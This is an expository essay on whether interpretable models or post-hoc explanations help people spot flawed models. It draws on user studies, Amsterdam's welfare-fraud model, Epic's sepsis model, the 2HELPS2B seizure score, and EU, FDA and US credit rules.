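Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model in person. Six were randomly assigned an explainable boosting machine, and five were assigned boosted trees with explanations from SHAP, a program that computes Shapley values. The two models were about equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904. Each participant had a printed tutorial and answered questions about the graphs.

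| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the team had replaced the age with 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The model had learned from 1994 data and might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
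| Someone had cut weekly working hours into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 misclassified people are not enough to improve a model | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems, even with lenient scoring that counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests. The questions also directed them to the right graph, for instance by asking how age relates to income. Yet participants rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

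The spike at 38, like the drop at 332 in the intensive care data, appeared because missing values had been replaced with an average. Both problems were visible as irregularities in a curve, but seven of the eleven data scientists didn't react to the spike. One of them saw it and explained it away: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

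A larger survey tested whether people respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. The 197 participating data scientists saw the same models but couldn't explore the data themselves. About half saw the normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

People given the additive model read their graphs more accurately than people given Shapley values, were more confident that they understood them, and found the work less demanding. This is some of the most direct evidence that an interpretable model is easier to check than an opaque one with explanations, although the two groups saw different models and different charts.

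The scrambled names made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially those using the additive model. But they had no significant effect on how many people voiced a suspicion or on how ready people thought the model was for use. Across all groups, 18% rated its readiness low and 14% were neutral, so about two-thirds thought it was ready. One participant with scrambled charts wrote that marriage, a college education and being white suggest a high income, "which makes actual sense".

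Part of the problem was that participants misunderstood the scale. Both tools plot a score, and when asked what it meant, only 1.9% of participants explained it accurately for the graphs of single features and 5.6% for the charts of single predictions. About half didn't understand it at all, and many of those mistook it for the outcome or the model's prediction. Someone who reads a log-odds score of 0.69 as a 69% chance will misjudge the model's curves, even if they know the subject well.

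Participants with more experience of machine learning read the graphs better and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but it suggests that practice helps. A hospital could train its doctors to read the scale, or relabel it in terms they already use, before asking them to review a model.

### Doctors, teachers and estate agents as inspectors

Unlike many data scientists, doctors usually know the subject but not the tools. Hegselmann and colleagues (2020) found that doctors could mostly read the curves of an additive model with pair terms, but had more trouble with complicated curves. This result is encouraging, and the experiment is closer than most to the work of a hospital's reviewers. But a doctor can correctly read from a curve that risk falls after age 100 without realising that the fall comes from a handful of patients. Experiments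 that measure how well people read graphs also need to include some wrong curves and ask doctors to identify them.

Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, measured doctors' confidence instead. Their neural network used the records of 30,389 patients with heart failure to predict whether a patient would die within a year. Its AUC was 0.725, versus 0.693 for the risk score doctors already used. The team showed 14 doctors different sequences of information about the network, including its accuracy, linear models and decision trees that approximated it, and a tool for changing a patient's features and seeing how the predicted risk changed.

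The doctors rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5. A program then searched for the sequence that produced the highest ratings. It mostly showed the sequences that had done best so far, but sometimes showed ones it had rarely used. Meanwhile, 30 computer scientists guessed how confident an average doctor would be.

The computer scientists often wrongly predicted what would raise doctors' confidence. They expected the highest confidence from a sequence with everything except the training method, but doctors rated four other sequences higher. The tool for changing a patient's features raised doctors' confidence considerably, and seeing whether the patient had survived raised it only a little, though the computer scientists had predicted the opposite. Doctors also rated the longest sequence lower than some shorter ones. With 14 doctors, these differences could be due to chance, so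 Lahav and colleagues planned to recruit more people.

The study doesn't test whether doctors understood the linear models or the trees. Maximising their confidence is also risky, because if the network had relied on a wrong feature, a graph that exposed it would have lowered the ratings, and the program would have learned to stop showing that graph. A system meant to help doctors find faults would need to reward correct judgments about the model, including that it is bad.

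Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested understanding directly among people who work in the relevant fields. One group of 168 people worked in education and saw models that predict which Portuguese pupils will fail, while another 168 worked in real estate and saw models that predict which houses near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw an interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and an opaque one (a random forest, with or without Shapley values), in random order. For each model, they had to predict the output for one pupil or house, then name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

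There was no significant difference between interpretable and opaque models on either task, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that an opaque model can be as easy to understand as an interpretable one.

That conclusion depends on what people saw. Everyone received an overview of the model, including which features mattered most, and in the tasks for the opaque model, the shading of each row showed the feature's importance. Someone could look up the most important feature without understanding a forest of trees. The comparison is therefore more a test of different summaries of a model than of the models themselves.

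The two interpretable models also had very different results, which the average obscures. In the housing survey, about 85% of people named the right feature, both in the group with the linear formula and in the group with the random forest and Shapley values. Among the 76 people with the decision tree, no single answer got more than 30 votes, so at most 39% were right. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree or at one of its ends, even though the overview gave a different answer. A tree may mislead people about which feature matters most even though it shows every step of the calculation. Some participants also misread the task and named the feature that mattered most for the pupil or house on the screen.

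The education data contained real examples of wrong features. The columns for absences and past failures covered all the school years in the data, including the year whose result the model had to predict. Bell and colleagues found this leak while exploring the data and left it in because it helped both kinds of model. The survey didn't ask the participants from education whether those columns belonged in the model, which would have tested their knowledge of schools. Its tasks mostly tested how well they could read a diagram.

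### Doctors who judge one case at a time

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing clinicians on a model that uses wrong features. They gave clinicians descriptions of patients together with predictions from a deliberately biased model, and some clinicians also saw explanations that could have revealed the bias. The biased predictions made diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations didn't correct this. The clinicians were diagnosing individual patients, and nobody had asked them to audit the model.

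Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with different levels of medical knowledge. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, both with and without the AI's help, and the AI was right on ten of them. The AI's answer came with one of four things, chosen at random: only a confidence figure, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a large language model that can process images.

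The AI's help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The change depended strongly on whether the AI was right:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

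Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They led to better accuracy overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. Suppose a shortcut fails for some group of patients, so that the AI is right about only half of them. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would lower people's accuracy for that group by about 4 points and the bare answer would lower it by 3, but an average over all patients would hide these losses.

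Readers also couldn't learn from the text what the classifier relied on, because the classifier made the diagnosis and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetrical, which is a textbook sign of melanoma. A reader could at best notice that the description didn't fit the picture.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with help from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without the AI, their first choice was right for only 11.5% of the images. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's answer without an explanation helped the most and written explanations helped the least, though the difference between them could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever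 explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors resist bad advice. That may be true, but these doctors' accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much. Someone who would have missed a diagnosis anyway can follow wrong advice without scoring any worse. The public started at about 70% accuracy, so bad advice could lower their scores much further. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of task difficulty.

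A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues counted people as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students, after adjusting for other differences. But this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and didn't know the diagnosis. Among both the public and the doctors, deferential people did worse without the AI, which would be expected whether they were following the AI or just didn't know the diagnosis.

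Half the participants in these experiments gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first and then reconsidered without it. Final overall accuracy was about the same for both groups. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 points among the public, though this could be chance. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, for those with written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's weights also corrected it better if they had first made their own estimate. The advice is therefore reasonable, though neither result is conclusive.

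A doctor who makes an independent diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, but this won't expose a shortcut when the two agree. If the network bases its diagnosis of melanoma on a ruler in the picture, and the doctor correctly recognises the melanoma, their diagnoses will match and nobody will have a reason to investigate.

### What people say they want

Researchers have used surveys and citizens' juries to ask the public how much accuracy they would give up for a model that people can understand. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people value interpretability but tend to put accuracy first when they can't have both. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard from experts and discussed the question before voting. The jurors generally favoured accuracy in medical examples but gave explanations more weight in areas such as recruitment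 and criminal justice.

These answers are useful to a hospital or government that wants to know what the public will accept. People may want an explanation so they can appeal a decision, or because they feel they are owed one, and neither reason depends on finding a flaw in the model.

Surveys of whether people want explanations are weak evidence about whether anyone would notice a wrong feature, because people can want an explanation without being able to use it. The data scientists in Kaur's study were confident that they understood their graphs but missed most of the planted problems. In the dermatology experiments, members of the public followed written explanations more than other kinds when the AI was right, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. If people can't tell how well an explanation is serving them, we can't infer much about how well it works from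 whether they want it.

The survey questions also tend to assume that the models use the right features, which is what an expert has to check. Suppose a survey offers a choice between an opaque model that is right 95% of the time and an interpretable one that is right 90% of the time. People who believe both figures have a good reason to choose the opaque model, but the figures come from test data. If the opaque model relies on a shortcut, it may be right far less often where people use it. A more informative survey would tell people that the 95% comes from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and ask how much accuracy they would give up for a model whose features a doctor could check.

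## Systems in use and the rules they must meet

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model whose features officials and residents could check. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, which would pick out the benefit applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

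Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, the additive model behind the readable pneumonia curves, so that officials could see why it had flagged an application. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The 15 features included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

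A list of 15 features is short enough for people without technical training to criticise. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, objected to an early version that used year of birth. The developers then removed that feature and others that might lead to discrimination. The council still opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, but the city went ahead without its support.

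### Bias, a repair and a new bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they erred more often against women and Dutch nationals.

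Whether a model is biased depends partly on what one counts. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports give these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
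| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The city decided to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the second row is the product of the first and the last ($0.530 \times 0.333 \approx 0.177$). If the model still flags 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, the share of them wrongly flagged can fall to 13.7% only if the share of those flags that are wrong falls from 33.3% to about 26%. That would widen the gap in the last row, where the figure for Dutch applicants is 39.6%.

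To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose investigators found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both groups to 50. The 60 Western applicants without problems count as 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25, so both groups still add up to 100. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether investigators found problems, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model.

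This worked on the earlier applications, where the two groups now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was about as likely as the caseworkers to find a real problem. In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

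The city gives a more favourable account on its openresearch.amsterdam project page. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports had more detailed evidence, with counts of right and wrong flags for each group, but those counts came from the city, which couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. And because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications. There is therefore only weak evidence either that the model did better than the old method or that it did no better.

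It may be fair to call the evidence of bias against women "inconclusive". Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, which is 22% more. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the figure would be about 4%. The city couldn't show that the model discriminated, but that didn't fulfil its promise to show that the model was free of discrimination.

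### Why readable features did not prevent the failure

A curve in an additive model doesn't show which people have which values of the feature. An official might approve a curve that gives applicants with more addresses a higher score, without knowing whether migrants have had more addresses than other applicants. To find that out, someone has to combine the model's scores with data on nationality, which the model doesn't contain. The city discovered the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, and it could have done the same with an opaque model.

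The labels were another problem, because the model learned from investigators' verdicts, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. The data also covered only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. A curve for assets therefore showed how assets related to an investigator's verdict among people who had already aroused suspicion. Officials could see that the model relied on assets and that assets predicted the verdict in the old data, but they couldn't tell from the curve whether the link held for all applicants.

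Then there was the number of problem cases. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If we treat these as the true rates, take the training rate as exactly half, and assume that the cases were otherwise alike, we can work out what a score of 0.56 means for a new applicant:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

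These odds correspond to a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a real 56% chance of a problem, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This is a rough illustration, because the 7% itself depends on caseworkers' judgement. On the model's log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.6 from the baseline and leaves every curve unchanged. Someone could therefore study all the curves, find nothing wrong, and still approve a model that flags far too many people. Lighthouse Reports think a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags but not the new bias, whose cause remains unclear.

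An additive model does make it easier to look for the cause. The difference between women's and men's average scores is the sum of the differences in each term:

$$\bar s_{\text{women}}-\bar s_{\text{men}}=\sum_i\left(\bar f_{i,\text{women}}-\bar f_{i,\text{men}}\right)$$

where $\bar f_{i,\text{women}}$ is the average contribution of term $i$ among women. If assets account for most of the difference, officials know which curve to examine first. They still need the results of investigations to learn which flags were wrong.

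Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting might reduce the bias against migrants as a group but leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. No choice of model would resolve this objection. Eight yes-or-no characteristics define 256 such groups, so a pilot with 1,600 applicants has an average of about six people in each, which is too few to test every group.

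None of these faults came from the model being readable, and an opaque model trained on the same verdicts would have had them too. Residents could challenge the features, and they got some of them removed. The city mostly needed better labels, a sample of ordinary applicants and a larger trial.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 throughout a hospital stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small, which is a simple and interpretable form. But it was proprietary and therefore closed to the clinicians who used it, and Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that researchers were worried about its opacity.

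In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

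A later study asked whether the model told doctors anything they didn't already know. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, and they then order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The team took each patient's highest score up to a certain moment, then moved that moment earlier:

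| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, the flags in the last row were no better than picking patients at random.

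The model's features included antibiotics, which Kamran and colleagues suggest may explain the poor result. When a doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes antibiotics, the score can rise and may trigger an alert about the sepsis the doctor already suspects. In such cases the model relies on a prescription that reflects the doctor's own judgement.

The drop is also partly due to less being known about a patient early on. When doctors placed their first order, the typical sepsis patient's record had 22 orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any information about orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Most of the drop in Epic's AUC may therefore reflect the harder task, and the rest is consistent with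 a model that depends on orders. The study covers only one medical centre.

Readable features would probably have helped here. Before the hospital switched the model on, a doctor who saw "antibiotic order" with a positive weight could have asked whether the model would only repeat what the staff already suspected. The Amsterdam officials had no comparable warning sign, because their problem was in the labels and the choice of cases.

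The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, is an ensemble of boosted trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. On the same visits, the first version's AUC for predicting sepsis before patients met the criteria was 0.65 to 0.84.

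Epic replaced a sepsis model of a simpler form with an opaque one, which did much better. Opacity may not be the reason, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local tuning. The new model may still rely on what clinicians do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication, procedures and nurses' assessments among its features, and any of these may reflect suspicion before a doctor orders a test. The definition of sepsis in the 2026 validation also required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who would have benefited most from a warning.

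False alarms also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### A seizure score that doctors add up themselves

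Many critically ill patients have seizures that produce no visible movement and appear only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals have to decide whom to monitor and for how long. The 2HELPS2B score, which Aaron Struck, Rudin and others published in 2017, gives points for six things:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
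| Any repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptiform discharges (sharp waves typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The name is a memory aid for the items, from "2H" for 2 hertz to "2B" for the two points for brief bursts. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* lists the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for a score of 0, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for scores of 1 to 5, and over 95% for 6 or 7. These figures fit a single formula:

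$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-3)}}$$

where $s$ is the score, so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. The whole model is the table and this formula. A neurologist can memorise it, calculate a patient's risk without a computer, and dispute any single point.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the seizure risk score on an independent group of patients from several hospitals and wrote a practical guide to using it. Doctors record an EEG, add up the points and decide how much longer to monitor the patient. A score of 2 or more calls for 24 hours of recording, and lower scores call for less. Struck's own university, the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reported in *Scoring system predicts seizure risk in hospitalized patients* (2020) that the validation showed the score to be accurate. Moffet, Subramaniam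 and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, studied it separately in people with head injuries and bleeding in the brain. The score isn't meant for patients who have had a cardiac arrest or who come to hospital for planned epilepsy monitoring.

The outcome here is much more objective than in the other two systems. A seizure is a physical event that a specialist can identify on an EEG, whereas "investigation-worthy" was an official's opinion, and the definition of sepsis depended on what doctors ordered. The score's items are also terms that neurologists had already standardised and used, so they knew what each one meant.

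The model needs only six items because a specialist does the difficult part, reducing hours of EEG recording to a few yes-or-no answers. If two specialists disagree about whether a pattern counts as a finding, the patient gets two different scores. A neural network could read the raw signal without a specialist, but then the specialist would have no list of findings to check.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

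The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its high-risk uses include judging whether someone is eligible for public benefits or creditworthy, so a system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. The Act does not require such a system to be interpretable.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a city. The supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

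An opaque model with post-hoc explanations could probably comply with both articles. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which suggests that the legislators expected some systems to need them. But the article also requires correct interpretation, and an official who relies on an unfaithful heat map or ranking of features will misinterpret the output, however carefully the supplier has documented the tool. A supplier that relied on post-hoc explanations would have a stronger case if it had tested them, for instance by changing features and checking whether the predictions changed as the explanations implied. It is still uncertain how strictly regulators and courts will read these articles.

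Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining a decision may require much less than explaining the model. Suppose an algorithm flags an application, and an official then finds undeclared savings and rejects it. The city could cite the savings and add that an algorithm had selected the case, without knowing why it did. In Amsterdam, the people who most needed protection were those investigated despite having done nothing wrong. It is unclear whether the right covers them, because that depends on whether the choice to investigate counts as a decision that significantly affects a person.

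The Act's rules on data are closer to what went wrong in Amsterdam. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and requires developers to examine it for possible biases. If more than half the cases in the training data were problems, but few in the population were, the data would raise questions under this article whether or not the model was interpretable.

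These duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Software that advises doctors in the United States

In the US, how much oversight medical software needs depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for the recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG.

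The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the review condition in guidance revised in January 2026. It recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, the intended patients, the inputs, the logic or methods behind the recommendation, the data used in development and the clinical validation results. The professional should also see the relevant facts about the patient and know which information is missing.

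A calculator for 2HELPS2B would easily satisfy the review condition, because its result is just the sum of six items. It also uses a doctor's findings as input, not the EEG signal itself. A network that processed the EEG signal directly would be a medical device, however well its results were explained.

It is less clear whether an opaque model that works on tables qualifies for the exemption. The guidance doesn't exclude machine learning, and a developer could supply everything on the list above, along with Shapley values for each patient. But a description of how the model was trained and tested doesn't give the basis for its recommendation about one patient. If the Shapley values credit a feature that the model barely uses, the doctor isn't reviewing the real basis either. The developer's case for exemption would be strongest if a doctor could use ordinary medical knowledge to reach or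 reject the recommendation from the displayed facts alone. The FDA has taken the view that professionals who face an urgent decision are unlikely to have time for an independent review, so a sepsis alert is a poor candidate for the exemption even if its model is interpretable.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its developer must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. The FDA has allowed many neural networks for medical images onto the market this way. US law thus lets developers of opaque models provide evidence of performance instead of an explanation, as London and other defenders of validation recommend.

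### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law sets the strictest requirement for accurate reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

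The commentary also suggests that a lender using a scoring system can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, then naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. With an additive model, this takes a few subtractions. Suppose an applicant gets −1.2 for the share of their credit limit in use, −0.8 for a short credit history and −0.1 for recent enquiries, while people who just passed average 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The shortfalls are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1, so the lender's letter should list the share of credit in use first and the short history second.

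An opaque model does not assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate them. Shapley values are a natural choice because, for a linear model, the version that is true to the model is nearly the same as the points calculation. The version that is true to the data could break the rule, because the lender might give the applicant a reason that played no part in the refusal.

When factors interact, even the right version has to use a convention to divide their joint effect. If high debt lowers the score only for people with unstable incomes, the credits will split the effect between debt and income. Naming both would still be accurate. But when the fourth and fifth largest credits are close, a different set of comparison applicants could change which reason appears in the letter.

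The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, warned in a 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It added that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the law and the regulation, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew the circular. A lender using an opaque model therefore complies only if it can show that its stated reasons match what the model used. It could test this on a sample of refusals by setting each stated factor to the level of a typical successful applicant and recording how much the score improves. For loans like those in the FICO challenge, where interpretable models were about as accurate as opaque ones, the lender could instead use an interpretable model and read the reasons directly from it.
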